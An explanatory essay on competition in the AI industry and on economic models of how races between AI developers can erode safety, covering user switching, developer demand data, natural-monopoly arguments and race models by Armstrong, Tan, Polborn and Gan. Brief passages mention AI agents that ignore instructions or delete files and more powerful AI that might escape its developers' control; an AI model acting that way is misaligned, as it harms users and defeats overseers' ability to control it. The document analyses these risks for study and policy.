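Most heavy AI users use more than one chatbot. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, three independent researchers, Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026), surveyed 388 people recruited mainly through technology forums. Of the 170 who gave complete answers about the tools they used, 82 percent had used at least two in the past six months, and the average was nearly three. Satisfaction with the top three was almost identical, at 3.80 out of 5 for Claude and 3.78 for both ChatGPT and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek.

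Awan and colleagues did find that ChatGPT users who had started with it rated it much higher (4.16 on average) than those who had come to it after another chatbot (2.82). They suggest that people get used to their first tool and judge later ones against it. But the difference could be survivorship bias, since people who started with ChatGPT and disliked it may have stopped using it. The group that came from another chatbot also had only 39 people. And the comparison was made only for ChatGPT, so it doesn't establish that people prefer whichever chatbot they adopted first.

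Users' behavior in early 2026 suggests that their loyalty is limited. Millions turned to Claude in late February, after OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon. Daniel McCarthy, one of Cohen's co-authors, says in the Robert H. Smith School of Business's *New Study Finds AI Assistant Market Isn’t Zero-Sum* (2026) that the number of active OpenAI users nevertheless stayed basically flat immediately afterward. Either many people added Claude without giving up ChatGPT, or new users replaced those who left.

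Claude is also keeping more of its new users. The share still using its website after six months rose from 25 to 45 percent, though more than half had stopped by then (Rijo, 2026, *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds*).

Switching chatbots may become harder as they store more of their users' preferences and past conversations. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a professional who has spent months teaching Claude their writing style. As with Airbus and Boeing, though, this would help every established chatbot keep its users, not just the largest.

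### What developers buy

Companies usually use a model through an API, which lets their software send it requests, and they pay by the token, a short piece of text. OpenRouter is a marketplace where customers can reach hundreds of models from competing suppliers through a single API, so switching between them is easy. If the best model were going to take the whole market, one would expect it to do so fastest there.

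In *Demand for LLMs* (2025), Andrey Fradkin, an economist at Boston University, studied three model releases in early 2025 using data from OpenRouter, a marketplace for language models. Use of a new model jumped at once and settled within a few weeks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet took its users mostly from the previous Claude Sonnet, with no obvious change in the use of rival models. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was fast and cheap, soon had more use than any model Fradkin compared it with, but none of those models lost users at the time. Popular apps also used a mix of models.

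Test scores and prices didn't fully explain which models developers chose. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 per million tokens and scored 60 percent on a programming test in its basic mode. Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25 and scored 73 percent, yet developers on OpenRouter used it less. Fradkin thinks Claude may have had qualities that the test didn't measure, or that developers stayed with it because of its brand or its fit with programming tools.

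*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) extended this work to December 2025 and added data from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Two of the four economists work at Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models, and Fradkin now also works at Amazon, which has invested $8 billion in Anthropic. Both companies therefore have a stake in the market, although the OpenRouter data came from public web pages.

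The most popular models on OpenRouter changed quickly in 2025. The top ten in December had about 60 percent of all use on the platform. The same ten had about 30 percent in September, and none of them existed in February. The top model typically kept its place for only a few months.

A company loses nothing when its own new model replaces its old one, so turnover among companies matters more, and it was also high. Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's company xAI each had the largest share at some point in 2025. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 each led an index of test scores by the firm Artificial Analysis for about a year. Other companies began to take the lead around April 2024, and by 2025 the leader was changing more often and the margins were smaller.

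The lowest price for a model about as good as GPT-4 also fell by a factor of roughly 1,000 within two years. A developer that stops improving its model can therefore expect its lead to lose most of its value.

But buyers don't all choose the cheapest option. "Open" models, which anyone can download and run, cost nearly 90 percent less than closed models with similar test scores, but they accounted for only about a quarter of use in December 2025. Several companies often sell access to the same open model, and even in those cases a 1 percent price cut went with only about 1.1 percent more use.

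Different models also lead in different kinds of work. Economists often measure concentration by squaring each firm's percentage share of the market and adding the squares, so a monopoly scores 10,000. Translation on OpenRouter scored nearly 8,000, about the same as a market split 89 to 11 percent between two companies. Many other uses, including programming and health, scored between 3,000 and 5,000. The score for all uses together was much lower, because the companies that dominated one kind of work didn't dominate the rest.

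*State of AI* (Aubakirova et al., 2025) makes the strongest claim for an early advantage. Aubakirova and colleagues work for OpenRouter and for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenRouter. Based on 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, *State of AI* argues that the first model to do a particular task well enough keeps the users who adopt it at that point, even after other models catch up. This would give a developer a reason to hurry, but it would win only one group of customers, not the whole market. The early users may also have stayed because the model suited them unusually well, in which case being first mattered less than it seems.

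The share of firms on Azure that used more than one model in a given month rose from about 25 percent in mid-2023 to nearly 50 percent in mid-2025. However, most of these firms gave one model more than 90 percent of their work, a pattern that Demirer and colleagues interpret as experimentation. OpenAI's models were the only ones widely used on Azure at the time, so many firms that used several models probably had only one supplier.

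Spending data give a better picture of competition between suppliers. Ramp, which analyses the spending of more than 70,000 American businesses, reported in June 2026 that 41 percent of them paid Anthropic and 39.5 percent paid OpenAI. According to the blog Sensemaker, Ramp also found that the companies spending most intensely on AI used several suppliers, and concluded that they were not locked in to any one of them.

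### More like browsers than messaging apps

AI clearly meets only some of the conditions for a single lasting winner. Unlike a messaging app, a chatbot works just as well if nobody else in the family has it. People can easily use two at once. Those who switch lose some saved history, and a developer on OpenRouter loses even less. In these respects, AI models resemble web browsers, whose market had a series of leaders.

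The advantages of size are a better reason to expect concentration, because training a leading model costs an enormous amount no matter how few customers use it. This has led to a debate about whether AI is a natural monopoly, meaning a market that one firm could supply more cheaply than several.

Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra, in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), describe competition between leading developers as fierce. But they argue that the market may become concentrated later because of economies of scale, and of scope (since one general model can serve many uses). They also worry about companies that own several stages of the business, from cloud computing to the finished product. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has raised similar concerns about access to data and computing power. A 2026 essay in the *Minnesota Law Review*, however, argues that AI is not a natural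 monopoly.

A market can be a natural monopoly and still support several developers. Suppose customers pay AI developers a total of $60 billion a year more than it costs to serve them, and each developer must spend $10 billion a year on training to keep up. Six developers can then cover their costs. A single developer could serve the whole market with $10 billion of training instead of $60 billion, so by cost alone this is a natural monopoly. But the other five aren't forced out, and customers who want different things from a model may be better off with all six.

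Now suppose the market doubles to $120 billion. If training still costs $10 billion, there is room for twelve developers. But if each developer responds by doubling its spending on training, there is still room for only six. The number of leading developers may therefore stay small however large the market grows, as long as customers keep rewarding whoever spends most.

The OpenRouter figures fit the second case fairly well. The number of companies offering closed models stayed at ten from April to December 2025, although use grew fast. By December there were 75 creators of open models, so it was evidently much easier to enter the market behind the leaders than to join them.

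Azoulay and colleagues expect a concentrated market for a different reason. Knowledge of how to build a model may spread, but a company also needs complementary assets, such as computing power and a way to reach customers. Established firms control many of these assets and can restrict newcomers' access to them.

Google's recent gains support this view, since Google has two advantages that did not come from being first with a chatbot. Gemini's share of visits to chatbot websites rose from under 9 percent to more than 27 percent in a year, which Similarweb attributes to Google's existing products, such as its search engine and the Android phone system. Google can also afford to give Gemini away. Cohen and colleagues estimate that the app earns about 60 cents per user a year, whereas Google's advertising business brings in over $260 billion.

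Claude is a partial counterexample, because Anthropic had no search engine or phone operating system to promote it through and still overtook OpenAI among businesses that use Ramp. But Anthropic depends on large cloud companies, including Amazon and Google, for computing power and some of its sales. On present evidence, a handful of well-funded companies will most likely share the market, and which of them has the best model will change often.

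### Could AI research make a lead permanent?

All of this describes a market in which people do most of the work of improving AI. A lead might last longer if AI did that work, since the company with the best model could use it to build the next one before its rivals caught up. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* were worried about this kind of automation, and they are well placed to know how far it has gone.

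Whether progress would accelerate depends on how quickly the research gets harder. Suppose each new generation of AI makes its developer's research b times as fast, but the following generation takes w times as much work. If the first generation takes 12 months, the nth takes

$$12 \times \left(\frac{w}{b}\right)^{n-1}$$

months. Now take two equally good developers, one of which started three months before the other, and let b be 2.

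If w is 3, the second generation takes 18 months and the third takes 27. The leader finishes each one three months before the other developer. This lead matters less as the generations get longer, and for most of the time both developers have equally good AI.

If w is 1.5, the second generation takes 9 months and the third takes less than 7. At first the leader is never more than one generation ahead. But 47 months after it started, the leader has completed 13 generations and the follower only 8. (The formula then predicts infinitely many generations by month 48, so something, such as a shortage of chips, would have to slow progress before that.)

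In both cases, the follower reaches every generation exactly three months after the leader. Faster research makes a three-month lead worth far more while it lasts, but it doesn't make the lead longer. To extend its lead, the leader has to use its better AI to hold the follower back or get more resources, for instance by outbidding the follower for chips or winning the customers whose payments would have funded the follower's next model. The follower can shorten the gap by copying the leader's work, though that is harder if the leader keeps its best models to itself.

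A shortage of chips may also prevent the acceleration from starting. AI can do more of the thinking that goes into research, but researchers still need computing power to test their ideas. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu used data on four leading developers from 2014 to 2024 to estimate whether more research labour can make up for a lack of computing power. One version of their model implied that it can, but another, which accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, implied that it can't.

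By the end of 2025, the gap between the leading AI company and its competitors was narrowing, which is some evidence that having the best model did not yet give a company a large advantage in building the next one. But these comparisons cover only released models, and AI may have been doing too little of the research by then for such an advantage to appear. If one company stayed ahead for several generations of models, by a growing margin, that would be much better evidence that leads have started to compound.

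## How can a race to be first lower safety when every developer fears a disaster?

Two kinds of model show how a race could lower safety even when every developer expects that a disaster would ruin it too. In one, a developer accepts some extra risk in return for a better chance of winning. In the other, a developer expects that if it holds back, a rival will take the same risk, so holding back would protect nobody. Both build on older work about races to invent.

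### A prize for coming first

Loury's *Market Structure And Innovation* (1979) describes several identical firms competing for the same invention. Each firm decides once how much to spend. A firm that spends more is likely to finish sooner, but luck also matters. The first firm to finish takes the whole prize, such as a patent.

When more firms join, each spends less because it is less likely to win, but the invention still arrives earlier on average. Say that one firm working alone would take six years on average. Two rivals might each spend less, so that either would need eight years by itself, but the faster of the two would finish after about four. (This uses Loury's assumption that a given firm is equally likely to succeed in every year.)

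Firms in such a race waste money because too many enter and because each spends more than is best for the group, ignoring how its effort lowers the others' chances. Belleflamme (2014), in *Patent races*, weighs this duplicated effort against the advantages of speed and of having several teams try different ideas. He adds that there is little evidence from real patent races, because firms file patents for many reasons and the races are hard to identify.

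A race that speeds up an ordinary invention may well do more good than harm. Bryan and Williams (2021), in *Innovation*, report estimates that research is worth much more to society than to the firms that pay for it, even after allowing for races. We can learn little from these estimates about an invention that might cause a disaster.

A simpler model shows how much of a prize the contestants can use up. In the basic contest that Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, analyses, a firm's chance of winning equals its share of everyone's spending. If a firm spends x and its rivals together spend Y, one more dollar raises its chance of winning by Y/(x + Y)². The firm stops when that extra chance, multiplied by the prize V, is worth exactly one dollar. With n equal firms, Y is (n − 1)x, and each firm spends

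$$x = \frac{n-1}{n^2}\,V$$

Suppose Alder and Birch compete for a prize of $100 million. Each spends $25 million for an even chance of winning, and so expects a profit of $25 million. If each had spent only a dollar, their chances would have been the same and each would have expected a profit of almost $50 million. With five firms, each spends $16 million and expects a profit of only $4 million, because together they spend 80 percent of the prize.

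Firms spend less when small differences in spending matter less. Corchón also describes the economist Gordon Tullock's 1980 version, which raises each firm's spending to a power before calculating the shares. The power measures how decisive the contest is, and a power of ½ halves what each firm spends.

### Paying with safety

The firms in these models spend money to get ahead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) instead models AI developers who get ahead by giving up safety. A journal published the model in 2016, and much of the later theory about AI races builds on it.

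Several teams compete to build the first truly powerful AI. Each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and µ, and each team chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. When µ is large, capability matters a lot compared with cutting corners.

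A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. Armstrong and colleagues call e "enmity". When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins. When e is 1, it thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams, with µ = 1 and e = 1, both start with a safety level of 0.8, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. If one team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01. Each extra win is worth about 0.8, so the team gains 0.008. The cut also makes its AI more dangerous, but this matters only if the team wins, which happens half the time, so the loss is 0.005. The gain is larger than the loss, so the team makes the cut, and the other team reasons in the same way. Both stop cutting at a safety level of 0.5, where the next cut would gain 0.005 and lose 0.005.

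In general, a cut of size ε gains a team ε × se/µ and costs it ε/n. Setting the two equal gives s = µ/(en), so the probability of disaster is

$$1 - \frac{\mu}{en}$$

whenever µ is smaller than en, and zero otherwise. For the two teams above, this is 50 percent. With five teams it is 80 percent, because each team has only a one-in-five chance of winning and so expects to bear the cost of its own carelessness only one time in five.

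The two teams gain nothing from the risk they take. Each still wins half the time, as it would if both were completely safe, but half of those wins now end in disaster, so each team's expected payoff falls from 0.5 to 0.25. Like the battery makers, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, even though each fears the disaster and fully accounts for its own share of the danger.

### How much do they fear it?

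The enmity e compares two fears and doesn't measure dislike, despite its name. It is what a team loses when a rival's AI works instead of its own, divided by what the team loses when its own AI causes a disaster instead of working.

Suppose a developer values its own success at $10 billion, a rival's success at nothing, and a disaster at minus $90 billion. Compared with success, losing the race costs it $10 billion and a disaster costs it $100 billion, so e is 0.1. Two such teams with µ = 1 would choose complete safety. They would choose less than complete safety only if e were above 0.5, meaning that losing the race was more than half as bad as a disaster.

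This limits what the model can explain. If developers think that AI could kill everyone, and that a rival's success would merely cost them money, e is tiny and the formula predicts no risk. The model applies to them only if they also dread the rival's victory. That may be plausible for governments that expect AI to determine which country dominates the world, but it is less plausible for two companies in the same city that both say they want AI to benefit everybody.

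### Knowing where the rivals stand

In the races so far, no team knew its own capability or any other team's. Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the risk when each team knows only its own capability, and when every team knows the capability of all teams. The table applies their formulas to four cases.

| What teams know | Two teams, µ = 1, e = 1 | Five teams, µ = 1, e = 1 | Two teams, µ = 10, e = 1 | Two teams, µ = 1, e = 0.5 |
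|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nobody's capability** | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| **Only their own** | 67% | 83% | 1% | 56% |
| **Everybody's** | 67% | 83% | 10% | 42% |

In every case, the teams are safest when they know nothing about their own or their rivals' strength. A team that learns it is weak has little chance of winning, so it loses little by making its AI more dangerous. The stronger teams know that weak rivals will do this, so they cut their own safety to stay ahead.

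When all capabilities are public, the leader's safety depends on the size of its lead. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s. To win, the second team must be less safe than the leader by at least Δ, which would give it a payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. Overtaking is therefore worthwhile when es is greater than Δ, and the leader has to lower its safety to Δ/e to prevent it. With e = 1, a leader ahead by 0.1 chooses a safety level of 0.1, so it causes a disaster nine times in ten. A leader ahead by 1 or more can be completely safe.

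This explains why public knowledge is worse than private knowledge when µ = 10. If teams know only their own capability, those below 2 cut corners, so there is a danger only if both teams are below 2, which happens 4 percent of the time. If capabilities are public, there is a danger whenever the teams' capabilities are within 1 of each other, which happens 19 percent of the time. With less enmity, as in the last column, public knowledge is better, because a team that can see it is well behind often prefers to let the leader win safely.

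These results depend on an extreme assumption, that the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relaxed it. In their model of two rival states, the chance that the first one wins is

$$\frac{1}{1 + \exp(-m\,d)}$$

where d is its lead in score and m is decisiveness. If m is 1, a lead of 0.1 gives it a 52 percent chance of winning. If m is 20, the same lead gives it 88 percent. Armstrong's model is the case where m is infinite.

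Races are usually more dangerous when they are more decisive, because giving up a little safety then raises the chance of winning by more. Decisiveness also determines whether public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge. In the example Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with µ = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, it is more dangerous only if decisiveness (m) is above about 6. Below that, close rivals have less reason to cut safety sharply, while those far behind can still see that racing is pointless.

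It's unclear how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a technology is a new version of an existing one, and low when researchers are still searching widely for something that works. New AI models are mostly improved versions of earlier ones, which suggests the race is highly decisive. But the leading developer has changed every few months, so a small lead evidently doesn't secure a lasting advantage.

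They use the Cold War to illustrate the effects of information. In the late 1950s, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about his country's long-range missiles. The United States couldn't check, believed it was far behind and built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 and learned that the Soviet Union had only 4. A false belief about a rival can therefore speed up a race, as it did among the biologists who overestimated how often someone else was working on their protein. The example is weaker evidence about safety, since building more missiles isn't the same as taking less care with each one.

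Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider the case where the loser can cause a disaster, since a developer that comes second may have run dangerous tests along the way. Both developers are then less careful, because each bears only part of the consequences of its own safety level. In the two-team example with no information, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 75 percent if half of the danger comes from the loser.

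A large lead may not be safe either. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models states that can deploy a technology before learning how to make it safe. In the model, a laggard that is only moderately hostile to the leader won't deploy the technology unless it catches up. But if the two are bitter enemies, a wide gap can be more dangerous than a narrow one, because the laggard may gamble on a technology it doesn't yet know how to control.

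### When holding back protects nobody

In Armstrong's model, a team that wins can always make the world a little safer by being more careful. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, studies a situation where this is no longer true. Two players can deploy AGI (artificial general intelligence, which matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work). Whoever deploys first bears the cost of deployment and takes the prize if the AGI works, but both players suffer the same ruin if it goes wrong.

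Suppose deployment costs $20 billion, the prize is worth $100 billion, and the AI has an 80 percent chance of working. If it fails, each player loses $500 billion.

- The player that deploys expects 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 500 − 20, which is a loss of $40 billion.
- The player that waits while the other deploys expects 0.2 × 500, which is a loss of $100 billion.
- If neither deploys, neither loses anything.

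Deploying loses a player money on average, but $60 billion less than letting the other player deploy. If each expects the other to go ahead, both will hurry to be first.

The size of the disaster doesn't affect this comparison. If a disaster cost each player $5 trillion instead, the one that deployed would expect to lose $940 billion and the other $1 trillion, so the gap would still be $60 billion. In general, if the AI works with probability π, the prize is V, the cost is I and each player loses D in a disaster, then both payoffs include the same expected loss, (1 − π)D. That loss cancels out, so deploying first is better whenever πV is greater than I.

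Tan calls the range of prizes for which players deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region":

$$\frac{I}{\pi} < V < \frac{I + (1-\pi)D}{\pi}$$

In the example, the region runs from $25 billion to $150 billion. A worse disaster, meaning a larger D, widens the region by raising the upper limit but not the lower one. Tan concludes that even a serious accident with a less powerful AI probably wouldn't slow the race, unless it led governments to change the payoffs.

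The algebra is right, but the conclusion needs an assumption that does most of the work: if one player waits, the other will certainly deploy, and just as dangerously. Suppose instead that the other player would deploy with probability q. Waiting then costs q(1 − π)D on average, and deploying is better only if

$$\pi V - I > (1-q)(1-\pi)D$$

With a loss of $500 billion each, this becomes 60 > (1 − q) × 100, so a player should deploy if it thinks the other is more than 40 percent likely to. With a loss of $5 trillion, it should deploy only if it is more than 94 percent sure the other will. The size of the disaster therefore matters again unless q is exactly 1, and a bad accident that made both players more afraid could lead them to wait.

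Tan describes a 2025 RAND Corporation study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon that reaches a similar conclusion. When the danger is large enough compared with the advantage of moving first, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a coordination game, in which each player is willing to hold back as long as the other does. Tan replies that the model describes players who haven't started racing, whereas in a race already under way the rival accelerates by default. The people involved may see it that way. But a rival working hard on AGI hasn't necessarily decided to deploy it no matter how dangerous it is, and may be racing only because it expects the first player to race.

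The result also requires second place to be worth almost nothing. If the follower keeps a share S of the prize, leading is better only when (1 − 2S)πV is greater than I. In the example, neither player would want to go first if the follower kept more than 37.5 percent. Several companies share the present AI market, so it is far from the winner-take-all contest Tan has in mind, although AGI could change that.

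In Tan's basic model, the danger is the same whoever deploys, but a developer that thinks it is more careful than its rival has a further reason to hurry. If the player in the example believes that its own AI would work 80 percent of the time and its rival's only 70 percent, the advantage of going first rises from $60 billion to $110 billion. This extra incentive grows with D, so the developers who worry most about disaster may have the strongest reason to race. If each developer believes it is the more careful one, both hurry, even though at least one of them is wrong.

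### Does safety slow a developer down?

All these models assume that making AI safer slows its development. In Armstrong's model, every increase in safety directly lowers a team's score. In Tan's, safety improves only with time spent on research before deployment.

Some safety work delays a release. If a developer spends two months checking whether a finished model would help somebody make a biological weapon, it releases the model two months later. But other safety work makes a product better. Customers won't pay much for an AI agent that ignores instructions or deletes their files, so a developer has to prevent these things anyway, and will probably sell more if it does.

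A small change to Armstrong's model shows how much this could matter. Suppose customers demand the first 0.6 of safety, so that only safety beyond that level slows a team down. No team then gains by going below 0.6, and the race can remove only precautions that customers don't notice. When teams have no information, the risk falls from 50 to 40 percent for two teams and from 80 to 40 percent for five.

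The aspects of safety that customers can't check may be the ones that matter most for preventing a disaster. An ordinary customer can tell whether an AI agent follows instructions today, but not whether a more powerful version would still do so if it could escape control.

### One finish line or many?

The models also assume a single race. If AI companies instead keep releasing new generations of AI systems, losing any one round matters less to them, which lowers e and makes each round safer.

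However, small risks add up over many generations of AI. If each generation had a 2 percent chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in 20 generations would be about 33 percent.

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race with many steps. Developers earn something at each step, and the one that finishes first also gets a large prize. Those that ignore safety move faster but risk a setback that wipes out everything they have earned. Developers tend to copy whoever is doing best.

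In a short race, the final prize matters most. Suppose that ignoring safety makes developers 50 percent faster. If the risk of a setback is below 33 percent, developers do better as a group when they all ignore safety, because they get the prize sooner. If the risk is above 78 percent, safe conduct spreads by itself, because developers who ignore safety usually lose everything. Between 33 and 78 percent, they would all be better off if everyone acted safely, but they end up ignoring safety.

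In a long race, the earnings along the way matter more than the final prize. Safe developers can then take over at a 60 percent risk of a setback, whereas reckless developers have the advantage at that risk in a short race. Developers are sometimes more careful than would be best for them as a group. But Han and colleagues count only the effects on developers. If a setback also harmed outsiders, society would want safety at much lower levels of risk than the developers do.

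How long the AI race lasts depends largely on whether being ahead helps a developer get further ahead. A developer that expects AI research to speed itself up may think the next year or two will decide the race for good, and will act on that belief even if it is wrong.

### Do developers know the risk?

In Armstrong's model, a team that chooses a safety level of 0.9 knows that its AI has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster. Real developers don't know the risk that precisely. When American physicists were building the atomic bomb, Edward Teller feared that it might ignite the atmosphere. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the team's calculations showed that this was improbable, but Teller and his colleagues stayed worried until after the first test.

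Uncertainty can make developers more careful if they allow for the chance that the risk is greater than it looks. It can also make a race more dangerous, because the developer that deploys first is likely to be one that underestimated the risk. Suppose an AI is too dangerous to deploy, but each of two developers has a 10 percent chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one deploys it is 19 percent. This can happen even if neither developer is greedy, reckless or interested in beating the other.

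In the model, each team also chooses its safety level once and keeps to it. A real developer can change its safety level if its own tests alarm it, so knowing more about its own AI may make the developer safer rather than more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues' warning is about information on how capable the teams are. Information on how dangerous the technology is could have a different effect, particularly if every team learned it at the same time.

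## Do more developers make the race more dangerous?

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a race between five teams is more dangerous than a race between two. More recent models differ on whether this holds in general. In a model the economist Mattias Polborn wrote alone in 2025, two rivals are the worst case, while in one he wrote with two colleagues in 2026, more firms mean more risk. The two models make different assumptions about where the danger comes from and what a new developer brings with it.

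### Why two rivals might be the worst case

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, models several players who each decide how far to loosen the restrictions on a risky technology. For AI, these could be limits on how much a system may do on its own. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, but loosening them past some point, which nobody knows in advance, causes a catastrophe that ruins everybody. That point is the same for all players, so the risk depends only on the least careful one.

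A player who is more careful than another therefore weakens its own technology without making anyone safer. It does better by matching the least careful player, so in equilibrium all players choose the same level of caution. The player who cares most about winning determines what that level can be.

The remaining question is whether that player wants to go slightly further than the rest. Polborn shows that a level short of complete recklessness can be stable only if

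$$\frac{N-1}{N^2} \times \frac{\pi}{1+\pi/N} \times \alpha \;\le\; \varepsilon$$

- N is the number of players.
- π is what winning is worth to the most eager player, as a fraction of what a catastrophe would cost it.
- α is how decisive the contest is. At α = 10, a player whose technology is 10 percent stronger than its only rival's wins about 72 percent of the time.
- ε is the "survival elasticity", the percentage by which the chance of avoiding a catastrophe falls when the players' restrictions become 1 percent looser. If that chance falls from 60 to 58.8 percent, which is a fiftieth of it, ε is 2.

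Suppose π is 0.1 and α is 10. The left side is then 0.24 with two players and 0.16 with five, so it takes less danger to hold back five players than two. A player that goes 1 percent further than the others raises its chance of winning by 2.5 percentage points against one rival but by only 1.6 points against four, because it has to beat all of them. Yet a catastrophe harms the player almost as much with four rivals as with one. With ordinary pollution, by contrast, each polluter's share of the damage shrinks as the number of polluters grows.

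Armstrong's model gives the opposite answer because only the winner's carelessness causes harm, and each team is less likely to win when more teams compete. In Polborn's model, every player ends up with a working product, so a reckless player endangers itself even if it loses.

If the risk rises in proportion to how loose the restrictions are, Polborn's formula gives a catastrophe probability of 19 percent with two players and 14 percent with five. The five-player figure is too low because the formula's condition only rules out gains from small steps, and at 14 percent one player would gain by jumping about 15 percent ahead of the others. Allowing for larger jumps raises the lowest stable risk with five players to about 16 percent, which is still slightly lower than the risk with two.

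The advantage of having five players also disappears if the newcomers are more eager to win than the original two. If one newcomer values winning twice as much (π = 0.2), the lowest stable risk rises to about 27 percent. With any number of players, there is also another equilibrium in which everybody drops all restrictions, since one player's restraint can't protect anyone.

### Sharing a fixed pool of resources

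In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), each firm divides its resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of disaster but delays AGI. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster.

They also find that firms expect to gain from reaching AGI only when the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. Wioletta Dziuda explained in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, that firms do this because one that holds back still suffers if a rival causes a catastrophe. The same is true in Tan's model.

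Suppose that success is worth $100 billion to the firm that achieves it and nothing to the others, and that a disaster costs every firm $300 billion. Say the risk of disaster is 10 percent with two firms and 30 percent with many. With two firms, the winner expects to gain 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 300 = $60 billion. With many, the winner expects 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 300, a loss of $20 billion. But a firm that lets a rival win expects to lose 0.3 × 300 = $90 billion, so each firm still wants to be first.

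Giving every firm more resources, such as more chips, always brings AGI sooner. It also makes AGI safer below the same cutoff and more dangerous above it.

The example suggests why. With two firms, a firm with an even chance of winning gains $15 billion from AGI on average (half of $60 billion minus half of $30 billion). Each firm can use part of its new resources to protect that gain. With many firms, AGI brings each firm a loss on average, and better-equipped rivals make that loss come sooner. A firm can reduce its loss only by winning, so it favors speed even more.

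A limit on chips could therefore make a race between a few firms more dangerous. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting them, so that they have enough resources to work on both safety and new capabilities.

### Separating the contest from the shared danger

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) asks how much of the danger comes from wanting to win and how much from other people bearing most of the consequences. His model covers the last stage of AI development, from an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each choose what share of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable, and a catastrophe at any lab ruins all three.

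In the model, racing labs spend half their computing power on this research and get through the stage in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If every lab had to spend the same share, set to maximize their combined profit, the stage would take 69 months and the risk would be about 6 percent. The delay lowers the risk because safety research continues in the meantime, and a year of safety research removes almost two thirds of the danger at every later level of capability.

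To see why the labs don't slow down by themselves, suppose one of the three considers finishing a month later. The delay lowers the lab's expected value by about 0.25 percent because later profits are worth less, and by another 2.5 percent because the lab is less likely to win. To make up for this, the delay has to raise the chance of avoiding a catastrophe by at least 2.75 percent. But this lab creates only a third of the danger, so it will slow down only if a month's delay by all three labs would raise that chance by three times as much, or about 8.3 percent. Under a common rule, the labs all finish later together and their odds of winning don't change, so an improvement of 0.25 percent is enough.

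Gan then removes each force in turn. The table shows the resulting chance of catastrophe.

| | Speed helps a lab win | Speed doesn't help a lab win |
|---|---|---|
| **Each lab counts a third of the danger it adds** | 75% | 12% |
| **Each lab counts all of the danger it adds** | 33% | 6% |

Removing the contest first lowers the risk by 63 points, or 91 percent of the difference between racing and the common rule. If labs already count all of the danger they add, removing the contest lowers the risk by only 27 points, or 39 percent of the difference. Either percentage alone would be misleading, because the contest and labs' disregard for some of the danger multiply each other's effects. A lab that ignores two thirds of the danger gives three times as much weight to everything it gains from speed, including its chance of winning.

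Adding labs strengthens both forces. The risk is 53 percent with two labs, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four or five. Gan keeps the total danger at any given speed the same regardless of the number of labs, so the increase comes entirely from the labs' incentives. In another version, where every lab adds its own danger, labs may race less hard as their number grows, but the total risk still rises as the number of labs goes from one to five.

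These numbers describe a scenario, not a forecast. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan adjusted the strength of the contest until racing labs chose to spend half their computing power on research. When he starts from a 25 percent risk instead, the common rule lowers it to about 4 percent, and the contest explains 44 percent of the difference on average over the two orders of removal, down from 65 percent. The common rule is also extreme, because it cuts research to 0.06 percent of computing power, which is practically a pause of several years. If the rule can delay the finish by at most 12 months, the risk falls only from 75 to 47 percent.

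### Sharing findings and slowing down alone

Gan finds that labs slow to the pace of the common rule if they all publish their capability results immediately. Each discovery then moves every lab forward by the same amount and adds to the danger at every lab. A lab that speeds up its research therefore brings the whole industry closer to the end without improving its own chance of winning the prize.

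Publishing findings is different from revealing how capable each lab is, because it lets a trailing lab catch up using its rival's research. In Armstrong's model, revealing capabilities made close races more dangerous.

Gan notes that in practice labs would publish late or keep some research private, which would bring back part of the contest, and that foreign rivals could also read the findings. His model counts only the danger from AI that escapes its developers' control and leaves out people who might use published findings to do harm, so it can't show that openness would be safer overall.

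One lab slowing down alone reduces the risk much less than a common rule would. If one of the three labs adopts the common rule's pace, the other two cut their research from 50 percent of computing power to 35 percent. The risk falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction when the rule binds all three. The lab that slowed down would also gain by speeding up again. For the same reason, Gan expects no slowdown from the voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026, which sets no limit on speed.

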